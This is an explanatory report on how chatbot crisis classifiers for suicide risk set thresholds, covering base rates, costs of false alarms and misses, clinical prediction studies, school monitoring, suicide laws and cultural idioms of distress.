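| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Required likelihood ratio | 3.3 | 10 | 50 |
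| Score threshold | 1.90 | 2.27 | 2.80 |
| Recall | 86% | 77% | 58% |
| Precision | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Risk cases missed per million conversations | 204 | 116 | 42 |
| False alarms per million conversations | 28,600 | 11,700 | 2,500 |

The company applies one rule and gives every user's welfare the same weight, yet a person at risk has an 86% chance of being flagged in Country A and a 58% chance in Country C. Two people who write the same words may be treated differently because the share of users at risk differs between their countries.

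If the company lowered Country C's threshold to 2.27, the value for Country B, recall would rise to 77%. For every million conversations, the service would find 19 more people and raise about 9,200 more false alarms, or roughly 480 for each additional person found. That is well over the 200 that the company said it would accept. In Country A, lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.90 would find 144 more people, with about 118 more false alarms for each, which is within that limit.

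Using a threshold of 2.27 in all three countries would make recall equal, but the company would in effect be treating one missed case as equivalent to 67 false alarms in Country A, 200 in Country B and 1,000 in Country C. Whether it should accept that difference to give people in crisis the same chance of being flagged is an ethical question.

Country C's base rate is a fifteenth of Country A's, but its precision is about half of Country A's because its higher threshold removes most of the extra false alarms. If both countries used a threshold of 2.27, precision would be 9.0% in Country A and 0.65% in Country C. Under the cost rule, precision can't fall below 0.5% in any country, because every flagged conversation has at least a 0.5% probability of being a risk case.

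By comparison, a default probability threshold of 0.5 would require a likelihood ratio of 1,999 in Country B. The service would then miss 85% of the people at risk, although its precision would rise to about 73%, which might look excellent to managers.

Small errors in the base rate have only a modest effect. If the company's estimate for Country B ranged from 0.04% to 0.07%, the threshold would lie between 2.34 and 2.16, and recall between 74% and 80%. Overestimating the base rate by a factor of two moves the threshold by 0.23, as far as overstating the harm of a missed case by the same factor, because the formula multiplies the odds by the cost ratio. But an estimate of zero, which the Rogan–Gladen method can easily produce, would make the required likelihood ratio infinite, and the service would never flag anyone.

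A better classifier narrows the gap in recall between countries. If the risk cases had a mean score of 4 instead of 3, the same rule would give a recall of 96% in Country A and 85% in Country C. These figures apply only to this example, because real scores rarely follow such simple curves. But for any classifier, if the costs and score distributions stay the same, a lower base rate never lowers the threshold and so never raises recall.

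### What rarity does to clinical prediction

Researchers who predict suicide from health records have struggled with low precision for years. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a systematic review, covered 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models scored 0.80 or higher on overall classification accuracy. But for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

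*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) comes close to a controlled demonstration of how base rates affect precision. Its American models ranked patients about equally well for both outcomes. A randomly chosen visit that preceded the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen visit that didn't about 85% of the time for attempts and 86% for deaths. Among patients with mental health visits who scored in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. Precision was about a twentieth as high for deaths as for attempts, even though the ranking was no worse.

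A study's design can hide the effect of a low base rate on precision. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* includes two algorithms with nearly the same likelihood ratio. One comes from a case-control study of children in American emergency departments. Researchers decide how many cases to include in such studies, and 47% of the children in this sample had harmed themselves. The algorithm had a likelihood ratio of 10.4 and a precision of 90%. The other algorithm, the model for suicide deaths after mental health visits, had a likelihood ratio of 11.0 and a precision of 0.3%. The first algorithm looks far better if only precision is compared, although its likelihood ratio was slightly lower.

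Precision is also higher when the outcome is more common. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the same meta-analysis calculates a precision of 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, which has a base rate of 2%, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same group, which has a base rate of 16%.

Researchers disagree about what follows from the low figures. The 2019 review concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use, and the meta-analysis concluded much the same about using them for screening and for deciding who gets treatment. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) asked instead how precise a model would have to be to justify its cost. They simulated American primary care patients and counted a programme as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each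 additional year of healthy life.

| Response to a flag | Annual health care cost per patient | Reduction in risk of an attempt | Precision needed for attempts | Precision needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

On these figures, a model can be good enough to decide who gets a phone call even if 99 of every 100 people it flags are false positives. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, use this result to argue that nobody can judge a precision figure without knowing what will happen to the people flagged. They are not neutral, since Fazel helped develop one of the tools they defend, but their argument follows directly from the cost rule.

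A good objection in the meta-analysis is that, at the low recall that was enough to make these programmes cost-effective, the model misses more cases than it finds, and many of the people it misses might have benefited from the same care. This objection is strongest where people with low scores lose treatment that everyone in the group should receive. It is weaker for a chat service, where the banner is added to whatever the chatbot already says, but it is still a reason not to treat cost-effectiveness as proof that a threshold is low enough.

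The clinical figures apply only partly to a crisis classifier. The effect of the base rate is arithmetic and applies to both tasks, but the strength of the evidence differs. A prediction model has to use information such as diagnoses and past hospital visits to predict an event months away, and the pooled likelihood ratios in the meta-analysis were only 6.5 to 9.9. A crisis classifier uses the same text that clinicians read when they assign the reference labels, and an explicit statement of suicidal intent could easily be hundreds of times as common in risk cases as in other cases.

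Suppose a classifier finds 80% of risk cases and raises one false alarm in every 2,500 conversations without risk. Even at a base rate of 0.05%, half of its alarms are correct. A classifier might perform this well on explicit statements, but is much less likely to do so on remarks about being a burden, which people also make when they are tired, ill or feeling guilty.

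## What false alarms and missed cases cost in different countries

If half of a service's alarms are correct, showing a helpline banner is easy to justify, but sending the police is much harder to justify. The ratio of the harm from one false alarm to the harm from one missed case depends on the action taken, so a service that can respond in several ways needs several thresholds. The ratio also depends on the country, because the same emergency call may bring a nurse in one place and lead to an arrest in another.

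### From a banner to an emergency call

A crisis banner is the mildest response. After a false alarm, the user only has to click it away, although people who see the banner every time they mention a bad day may stop reading it. A miss leaves someone without a helpline number they might have used. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review on an app company's website, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 invented cases of suicidal thinking.

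Besides showing a banner, the chatbot can reply more carefully, for example by asking how the user is feeling or refusing to give details that could be dangerous. A false alarm then makes the answer less useful, so a crime novelist may get sympathy instead of help with a plot. A missed case is worse than a missing banner, because the chatbot may keep answering a person in danger as if nothing were wrong.

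Notes carried between conversations make both false alarms and missed cases last longer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Without such a note, a user who described despair on Monday could ask an ordinary-looking question on Tuesday and get an ordinary answer. In test scenarios where signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread over several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 39%, though OpenAI doesn't give the before and after rates.

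A mistaken note could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in later conversations. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That result is reassuring about ordinary chats, but less reassuring about cases where the note is wrong and the user's request is ambiguous.

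Human review also reduces privacy. After a false alarm, a stranger has read an intimate conversation unnecessarily and has less time for the next one. If the software misses a case, no reviewer sees it, though a person might have understood it better.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature that combines human review with a notice to someone the user knows. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason but no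 transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

A false notice can frighten a friend and reveal something the user wanted to keep private. The warning and the user's choice of contact both reduce that harm. Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts about their teenagers. Teenagers have less choice about who finds out, so a false alarm in a hostile home could do far more damage.

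The opt-in design also causes missed cases. If a user has not nominated anyone, the system sends no notice, however clear the danger. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

The most drastic response is to call emergency services. A call can save a life when the danger is immediate, so missing such a case is extremely serious. But a false alarm can bring police into someone's home or lead to a forced hospital stay. In September 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

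The table gives each action an invented cost ratio and applies the threshold formula to the invented Country B, where the base rate is 0.05%.

| Action | False alarms as bad as one miss | Probability threshold | Recall | False alarms per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 200 | 0.5% | 77% | 11,700 |
| More careful reply | 100 | 1.0% | 69% | 6,200 |
| Safety note | 50 | 2.0% | 61% | 3,200 |
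| Human review | 20 | 4.8% | 49% | 1,200 |
| Notice to a trusted contact | 10 | 9.1% | 40% | 550 |
| Emergency call | 1 | 50% | 15% | 28 |

If the company used the banner's threshold for everything, it would make 11,700 needless emergency calls per million conversations. If it used the emergency threshold for everything, 85% of the people at risk would not see a banner.

Human review can make notices much more accurate. Suppose every user has a trusted contact, and reviewers read all conversations above the 4.8% threshold. They confirm 90% of the true risk cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. For every million conversations, contacts would receive 219 correct notices and 60 false ones. Sending notices automatically at the 9.1% threshold would produce 198 correct notices and about 550 false ones. Review would therefore produce slightly more correct notices and about a ninth as many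 false ones, but strangers would have to read more than 1,400 private conversations.

### False alarms in American schools

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published error rates for their flags, so the nearest measured evidence comes from software that monitors students' school accounts. One such product, Gaggle, monitors roughly 6 million students in about 1,500 American school districts, according to Fortune (2025). It looks for threats and nudity as well as signs of self-harm.

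*Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), reports on records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Gaggle software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

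Precision of about one-third would be more than enough for a helpline banner, although the figure covers every kind of alert and relies on the judgement of school officials, not clinicians. But an alert in a school can have much more serious consequences. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation for anyone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The figures don't show how many of the 72 hospitalisations were justified. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember these examinations as traumatic.

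Schools also report benefits. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, reports that alerts in one year concerned nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of enrolment. A counsellor there valued the alerts as a chance to meet and build relationships with new students. A false alarm may therefore do little harm, or even some good, if it leads only to a friendly conversation.

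Gaggle claims that it saved 5,790 student lives between 2018 and 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls the metrics behind that number shaky and notes that Gaggle designed them. A credible count would require a comparison with similar, unmonitored students.

### Deriving the required accuracy from costs

Ross and colleagues derived their precision requirements from published costs and trial results. They divided their simulated patients into 1,000 levels of risk, matched to national rates of 175 suicide attempts and 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year. A model with a chosen sensitivity and specificity then flagged some patients. Evaluating each flagged patient cost $76. Treatment added to the cost for those who accepted it, but lowered their risk of an attempt for 12 months.

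The simulation followed the patients for the rest of their lives and compared their costs and years of healthy life with those under usual care. Ross and colleagues ran it with many combinations of sensitivity and specificity to find which stayed within their limit of $150,000 per year of healthy life. At 95% specificity, a model needed a sensitivity of 17% to justify follow-up calls and 36% to justify cognitive behavioural therapy.

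A simple formula comes close to the precision that the full simulation requires:

required precision ≈ cost per flagged person ÷ (reduction in risk × value of preventing one attempt)

The published results imply that preventing an attempt is worth about $130,000, including the chance that the attempt would have been fatal. An evaluation and follow-up calls cost $172 and reduce the risk of an attempt by 17%, so the required precision is 172 ÷ (0.17 × 130,000), or about 0.8%. With the same value per prevented attempt, therapy requires a precision of 1.7%, after allowing for the 10% of patients who decline it. Both figures match the simulation.

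This formula does not include the base rate. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the population's risk, the precision needed for follow-up calls stayed between 0.77% and 0.81%. But the sensitivity needed to reach that precision was 34% at half the risk and 8% at double the risk.

The effectiveness of the response matters much more. Halving the benefit of the calls doubled the required precision, to 1.6%. By the same logic, if a helpline helps half as much because callers struggle to be understood, a flag that leads to it must be right twice as often to justify the same cost. A spending limit of $50,000 per healthy year also raised the required sensitivity for follow-up calls from 17% to 57%, so a poorer health system might reject a model that an American one would accept.

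There is reasonable evidence that this kind of contact helps. The 17% reduction comes from a meta-analysis of nine randomised trials, six of postcards or phone calls and three of home visits by nurses (95% confidence interval 3% to 29%). However, most of the evidence on such treatments comes from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Ross and colleagues found no trials in outpatients flagged by a model. A banner could also have a much smaller effect, because it leaves the user to make the call, whereas in the trials a service contacted the patient.

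Ross and colleagues also left out possible harms such as stigma, because they had no primary care data on them. Including those harms would raise the required precision, perhaps by a lot in places where people identified as suicidal can lose a job or a marriage.

### Criminal law, police and helplines

Attempting suicide is a crime in about 25 countries. UnitedGMH's *How to Advocate for Suicide Decriminalisation* (2025), a campaign group's guide, lists 24, including Nigeria, Bangladesh, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Pakistan, which is not on that list, restored criminal penalties in May 2026, when its Federal Shariat Court overturned a 2022 reform. The ruling alarmed psychiatrists, according to IANS's *Pakistani court restoring criminal penalties for attempted suicide sparks concerns* (2026), and an appeal is under way. Lifeline International's *Country Progress*, an online tracker, also counts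 25 countries, plus 27 where the law is unclear.

In Nigeria, a suicide attempt carries a one-year prison term, and up to five years in the state of Jigawa, according to The Standard's *Nigeria rethinks criminalisation of suicide*. That may change soon, as the cabinet approved a reform in August 2026 and a Senate bill passed its second reading in October. The bill's sponsor, Asuquo Ekpenyong, argued that existing laws contradict each other, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The mental health act treats an attempt as a psychiatric emergency, while the criminal codes punish it.

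These laws punish attempts, so a user in Lagos who only describes suicidal thoughts has probably committed no offence. But even a correct alert can do harm if it leads police to someone who has already made an attempt.

This changes both the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss. Suppose police involvement doubles the harm of a false emergency call and halves the net benefit of a correct one. In the table above, a false alarm would then be four times as bad as a miss. The threshold would rise from 50% to 80%, and recall would fall from 15% to 7%.

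It is hard to measure how far laws against attempted suicide deter people from seeking help. The International Association for Suicide Prevention, which campaigns for their repeal, states firmly in its *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2026) that they do deter people. The paper describes survivors' accounts of police at hospital bedsides and fears of arrest that affected whether anyone called an ambulance. But it also lists the effect of unenforced laws on help-seeking as a gap in the research.

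The argument that punishment prevents suicide is even weaker. IASP cites a comparison of 20 countries that criminalise suicide attempts with 20 that don't, which found no substantial evidence that suicide rates were consistently lower in the countries that criminalise them.

Repealing the law against attempted suicide can also change who responds. When Malaysia removed the offence in 2023, it authorised crisis intervention officers to take people into care instead of custody. Singapore's police moved from enforcement to crisis support. Kenya is harder for a company to judge because its High Court declared the offence unconstitutional in January 2025, but the provision remains in the penal code and IASP warns that enforcement may continue.

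Notifying relatives carries its own risks where suicide brings shame on a household. IASP describes families who conceal attempts and face social and financial consequences. In such places, a message to a friend the user chose could be safe even when an automatic message to a parent would not be.

A banner's usefulness depends on the service it points to. Lifeline International believes half a billion people lack access to a good 24-hour crisis line. Where ThroughLine does list a helpline for a country, that helpline may not offer support in every language spoken there.

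The banner achieves little if it connects a Hausa speaker to someone who speaks only English. Under the cost rule, missing that user is then less harmful, so the threshold should rise. But people with the worst services would then also get fewer flags. It would be better to improve the response, for instance with a safety plan in Hausa, so that each flag helps more.

### The case for flagging everything

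Some people might argue that no number of false alarms could outweigh a missed case, because a death can't be undone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. She had not told her therapist, parents or best friend about her suicidal thoughts. An alert might have given one of them a chance to help.

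The argument almost works if a flag only displays a banner. Flagging every conversation would then put a permanent helpline link on the page, which would do little harm, though users would probably soon stop noticing it. If people have to review each flagged conversation, the volume is much harder to manage.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and each review takes five minutes. The service would need about 150 reviewers working eight-hour shifts at the review threshold in the table, about 1,260 at the banner threshold, and more than 100,000 to review every conversation. With too few reviewers, urgent cases could wait for hours behind false alarms.

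There is little direct evidence that false alarms overload staff. Officials in Lawrence changed Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts, which suggests that the alerts had become a burden, but Lurye doesn't report any urgent case that staff missed as a result. A service can also review the highest-scoring cases first, so that most false alarms delay only other low-scoring cases. However, people who get low scores because they express distress indirectly would then wait longest.

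People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. In the survey behind *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, some people turned to AI because they feared consequences they couldn't control. A chatbot that alerts relatives or police would bring back that fear. If a lower threshold for notices raised recall from 40% to 60%, but a third of the people at risk stopped mentioning their thoughts, the service would reach no more people than before. Those who stopped would also lose the banner and the more careful replies.

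That survey covered people's reasons for using AI and did not test whether alerts change what they write. The effect could be small if the user chooses the contact and gets a warning first, as with Trusted Contact. A banner that notifies nobody gives people much less reason to hide their thoughts.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

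From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, and the reports must not include personal information. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

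New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and a referral to crisis services. Neither state's law sets a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate, or requires operators to notify relatives or the police. Both laws penalise a missing referral but not an unnecessary one, which gives operators a reason to set a low threshold for the banner.

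California's annual figure will be a count of alerts, so a higher number could mean better recall, more false alarms or more users in distress. The law doesn't require a breakdown by language, so the total could look adequate even if the classifier missed most of the Spanish-speaking users at risk.

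## How people express suicidal distress across cultures

In the invented comparison of Countries A, B and C, risk cases scored alike everywhere, but people describe despair in different words. Suppose risk cases from a minority community in Country B have a mean score of 2 instead of 3 because the classifier was trained on few examples of how that community talks about suffering. With the threshold at 2.27, recall is 39% for that community and 77% for everyone else.

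Anthropologists and psychiatrists have studied such differences for decades. Most of their measurements concern depression, and the evidence on suicidal thinking is much thinner.

### Idioms of distress

The anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idiom of distress" in 1981. Cork, Kaiser and White (2019), in *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions*, quote his 2010 definition of these idioms as "socially and culturally resonant means of experiencing and expressing distress in local worlds". An idiom of distress is not a diagnosis, and the distress it expresses may be mild or severe and may come from a marriage, a debt, a war or an illness.

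In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association adopted a broader term, "cultural concepts of distress", in DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. The term covers cultural syndromes (sets of symptoms that a community recognises as occurring together), idioms of distress, and local explanations of what causes suffering. One expression can belong to more than one of these groups. Cambodians who speak of *khyal cap*, or "wind attacks", may be naming the cause of their symptoms or just telling someone that they feel bad.

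DSM-5 lists *kufungisisa*, the Shona expression for "thinking too much", as both an idiom of distress and an explanation for distress. More than 130 studies have reported similar phrases, which occur in many languages. For *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* (2015), den Hertog, de Jong and colleagues interviewed 20 members of a small community that war had displaced from Angola and Namibia, where about 95% of people had no job. The interviewees described "thinking a lot" as a common experience of going over personal and family problems. It could make people sad, withdrawn or physically unwell, and they coped with it through company, distraction and prayer. The researchers concluded that the phrase need not indicate a mental disorder.

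A crisis classifier can therefore miss distress by treating "thinking too much" as ordinary English, or raise false alarms about people who are worried about the rent if it takes the phrase as a symptom of depression.

Some idioms also indicate how severe the distress is. For *Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries* (2018), Lasater, Beebe and colleagues asked pregnant women, new mothers and health workers in rural Mali about the problems women faced. The Bambara terms they collected run from *gèlèya* (difficulties) through *tôôrô* (pain) and *hamin* (worry) to *dusukasi* (a crying heart), and people said each could lead to the next. Translating all four into English as "I'm struggling" would lose that order. But *tôôrô* can refer to anything from a bruise to despair, so even a Bambara speaker would need the rest of the conversation to judge how serious it is.

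Researchers have often built such terms into questionnaires. Cork and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on these questionnaires and found that they had moderate to high validity. However, many of the papers described their translations too briefly to assess, and none earned the top rating for translating idioms into another language and back. A company that copied a list of idioms from this literature could easily copy translation errors too.

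### Asking about the heart-mind in Nepal

*Detection of depression in low resource settings* (Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues, 2016) measured how well an idiom indicates depression in Chitwan, a district in southern Nepal where many patients cannot read and health workers have to read questionnaires aloud. No Nepali word matches the English "depression". Nepalis distinguish between problems of the heart-mind, which they regard as the organ of emotion and memory, and problems of the brain-mind, which they regard as governing reason and social behaviour. Heart-mind problems are common and carry little stigma, but people are ashamed of brain-mind problems because they suggest madness.

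The team first translated the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire with nine questions about the past two weeks. A patient scores from 0 to 3 on each question, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as positive. Literal translation failed in several places. "Feeling down" made no sense, so the translators used words for frustration and despair. They also added *ijjat*, the social standing that a person can lose for the whole family, to the question on self-blame. People struggled to count exactly how many days they had felt bad, so the final version offered less exact answer choices and pictures of water glasses filled to different levels.

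Researchers then gave the questionnaire to 125 randomly selected patients and asked whether they had experienced heart-mind or brain-mind problems in the past two weeks. Counsellors who did not know the scores gave each patient a structured diagnostic interview and identified 17 as depressed.

Of those 17, 16 reported heart-mind problems, a sensitivity of 0.94. But so did 79 of the 108 patients who were not depressed, which gives a specificity of only 0.27. A "yes" raised the probability of depression from 14% to just 17%. A "no" was more informative, since only one of the 30 patients who gave that answer was depressed. By contrast, only 12 patients admitted to brain-mind problems, but eight of them were depressed.

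Kohrt and colleagues asked patients the heart-mind question first. They asked those who said yes whether the problem interfered with their daily lives, and only those who said yes again needed the full PHQ-9.

| Approach | Full questionnaires | Depressed patients found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-mind question alone | 0 | 16 of 17 | 79 | 17% |
| PHQ-9 for everyone, cutoff 10 | 125 | 16 of 17 | 22 | 42% |
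| PHQ-9 for everyone, cutoff 11 | 125 | 15 of 17 | 18 | 45% |
| Two questions, then PHQ-9, cutoff 10 | 59 | 15 of 17 | 18 | 45% |

The gate halved the number of full questionnaires, which reduces the workload for a clinic with few staff. It also cut false positives by 18% and still found 88% of the depressed patients. But it was no more accurate than raising the PHQ-9 cutoff from 10 to 11, which gave exactly the same errors.

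The study also included only 17 depressed patients, so the 95% confidence interval for the gate's sensitivity runs from 62% to 98%. Kohrt and colleagues tested the gate on the same patients they used to design it.

Screening with idioms has missed far more cases elsewhere. Kohrt and colleagues cite an earlier pooled analysis of 20 studies, which found a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.78 for depression. The positive likelihood ratio was therefore about 2.8, compared with 1.3 for heart-mind problems in Nepal.

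These figures all concern depression. Most depressed people are not suicidal, and none of these studies measured how well an idiom identifies suicide risk. Even if an idiom were as informative about suicide risk as the pooled result is about depression, it would raise a base rate of 0.05% to only 0.14%, well below the 0.5% threshold for a banner in the earlier example. It could still matter when combined with other evidence. If the same message contained a second, independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 4, their combined ratio would be 11, just above the 10 that Country B requires.

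The "no" answers are the most useful part of the Nepal result and the hardest to carry over to a chat service, because the patients who gave them had been asked about the heart-mind. A user who never mentions the heart-mind may not have been asked, and a service that treated that silence as a "no" would wrongly rule out people who expressed their distress in other words.

### How people talk about suicidal thoughts

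The limited evidence on suicidal thinking itself comes mainly from small interview studies. In *The prevalence and clinical presentation of antenatal depression in rural South Africa*, Rochat, Tomlinson and colleagues (2011) had Zulu-speaking researchers interview 109 pregnant women at a clinic. Thirty of the women reported suicidal thoughts. They tended to say they would be better off dead, not that they intended to harm themselves, but 24 of the 30 had also thought about how they might do it.

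A rater who saw only the phrase "better off dead" would have put most of these women at level 1 of the Columbia scale, at least two levels too low. The interviewers learned about the plans by asking the women.

The phrase mentions death, so it is not strictly indirect. Other women in the study did speak indirectly, saying that they felt like disappearing or that it would be better if they weren't around. The invented user in Manchester wrote something very similar, which is a reason not to think indirectness is specific to Africa or Asia.

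An outsider may not know the circumstances behind some expressions of distress. In *Understanding the experience and manifestation of depression in adolescents living with HIV*, Willis, Mavhu and colleagues (2018) interviewed 21 teenagers in Harare, Zimbabwe, who had just been diagnosed with major depression. *Kufungisisa* ("thinking too much" in Shona) was one of their most common terms for depression. Five described wanting to stop their HIV treatment in order to die, which Willis and colleagues call "slow suicide". A teenager's message about being fed up with tablets could therefore be a serious warning or a complaint about side effects. Because everyone in the study was already depressed, it can't show how often either expression signals risk among teenagers in general.

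Bodily complaints are even harder to interpret. Experts interviewed for *You wished the ground would open and swallow you up*, a 2025 study of suicide prevention among Asian American and Pacific Islander veterans, said that these veterans may describe suicidal distress in physical terms. Some researchers call this "hidden suicidal ideation". That may be accurate, but people often complain of headaches and exhaustion, so a classifier that flagged messages for these complaints alone would produce a great many false alarms.

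Culture also affects how best to ask about suicide. Böttche, Kampisiou and colleagues (2021), in *From Formative Research to Cultural Adaptation*, adapted a psychological treatment for Arabic-speaking refugees in Germany. Opinions were divided among the 11 Arabic-speaking mental health professionals they consulted, but six advised raising suicide gradually, for example by first asking about thoughts of not waking up in the morning. Suicide is a crime in some Arab countries, which is a reason to start cautiously, but German clinicians must establish clearly whether a patient is suicidal. The final version asks an indirect question first, then asks directly about thoughts and plans. This approach is sensible, but the team did not test whether it leads more people to disclose suicidal thoughts.

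### People who hide suicidal thoughts

Some people hide their suicidal thoughts. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries, all of whom had had suicidal thoughts at some point, whether they had ever denied or concealed those thoughts from a doctor or clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

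This finding runs against the expectation that Americans are open about suicidal thoughts and East Asians hide them. A low figure may partly reflect fewer appointments or fewer questions, since a person who has never seen a clinician about their mental health has had no chance to hide anything from one. The survey also missed anyone who concealed their suicidal thoughts from the researchers.

The survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* suggested that people who hide their distress from a doctor don't necessarily hide it from a chatbot, but some presumably tell neither.

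A company's recall figures can overstate how many people at risk its service reaches. Suppose 100 users in a country are having suicidal thoughts, 40 of them write something that a trained reader would recognise as a sign of risk, and the classifier flags 32 of those 40. Recall against the readers' labels is 80%, but the service has reached only 32% of the people at risk. In a country where 80 of the 100 write something recognisable, the service would reach 64% with the same recall. Changing the threshold cannot help the service find people whose messages contain no sign of risk.

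### The cultural model of suicide

In 2010 the psychologist Joyce Chu and colleagues tried to organise what was known about culture and suicide into one model. It has four factors:

- **Cultural sanctions** are a community's views on whether suicide is ever acceptable, and on which events are shameful enough to make it seem so.
- **Idioms of distress** affect how people express suicidal thoughts and whether they express them at all.
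- **Minority stress** is the strain of discrimination and of living as a member of a minority.
- **Social discord** is conflict with, or rejection by, family and community.

*Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations*, a 2026 article on clinical practice in Canada, reports that these four factors cover 228 of the 240 culture-specific findings (95%) in the North American research. This is good evidence that the list is fairly complete for North America. It doesn't show that the factors predict anything, because four such broad categories can cover many findings.

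A later study, *Cultural pathways for suicidal ideation and behaviors* (Chu, Maruyama and colleagues, 2020), was a better test of the model. It applied path analysis to data from 1,077 adults who belonged to an ethnic minority, were LGBTQ, or both. Path analysis is a statistical method that estimates how much of the link between two factors is direct and how much runs through an intermediate factor.

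Family conflict and minority stress were both linked to suicidal thoughts and attempts. Depression and hopelessness explained part of the link, and culturally specific forms of distress, or idioms of distress, explained another part. Together, they explained the whole link between minority stress and suicidal thoughts. Family conflict also had a direct link, whose strength depended on the person's cultural views about suicide. Idioms of distress predicted thoughts and attempts alongside depression and hopelessness, which suggests that a questionnaire or classifier limited to standard symptoms would miss useful information.

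Path analysis alone can't establish causation, since people who already feel suicidal may also quarrel more with their families. The participants were young (average age 24), and 447 were Asian American while only 60 were Black. They also belonged to minorities, so the results may not apply to a majority population such as Japanese people in Japan.

The model is most useful to a crisis classifier as a list of things to look for. A message about a family's disgrace may contain no word for sadness, and an American reader might take it for gossip. If the user's community regards that disgrace as unbearable, the message could be the most important sign of risk in the conversation.

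### What people have in common

The World Mental Health surveys found much the same risk factors for suicidal thinking in all kinds of countries: being female, young, unmarried or less educated, and having a mental disorder. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that suicidal thinking is a different thing in every culture. The strongest psychiatric risk factor did differ, with mood disorders strongest in high-income countries and disorders of impulse control strongest in low- and middle-income ones.

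Rochat and colleagues also found more similarity than they had been led to expect. Of the 68 South African women who reported a depressed mood, 44 described it in purely emotional terms, most often as sadness, and only five in purely bodily terms. Standard diagnostic questions worked well with these women.

Larger studies have tested whether translated questionnaires measure the same thing in different groups. A questionnaire has measurement equivalence if people with the same underlying level of depression are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. Researchers check in turn whether the questions group together in the same way, whether each question is equally closely tied to depression, and whether equally depressed people give the same answers on average. If the last check fails for a question, groups may score differently even when they are equally depressed.

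The biggest of these tests, *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017), compared the PHQ-9 answers of 23,182 Amsterdam residents of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin. The questionnaire passed every step, and by the study's standard, no question was biased. Language made no important difference for Turkish participants, who answered in Turkish or Dutch, or for Ghanaian participants, who answered in English or Dutch.

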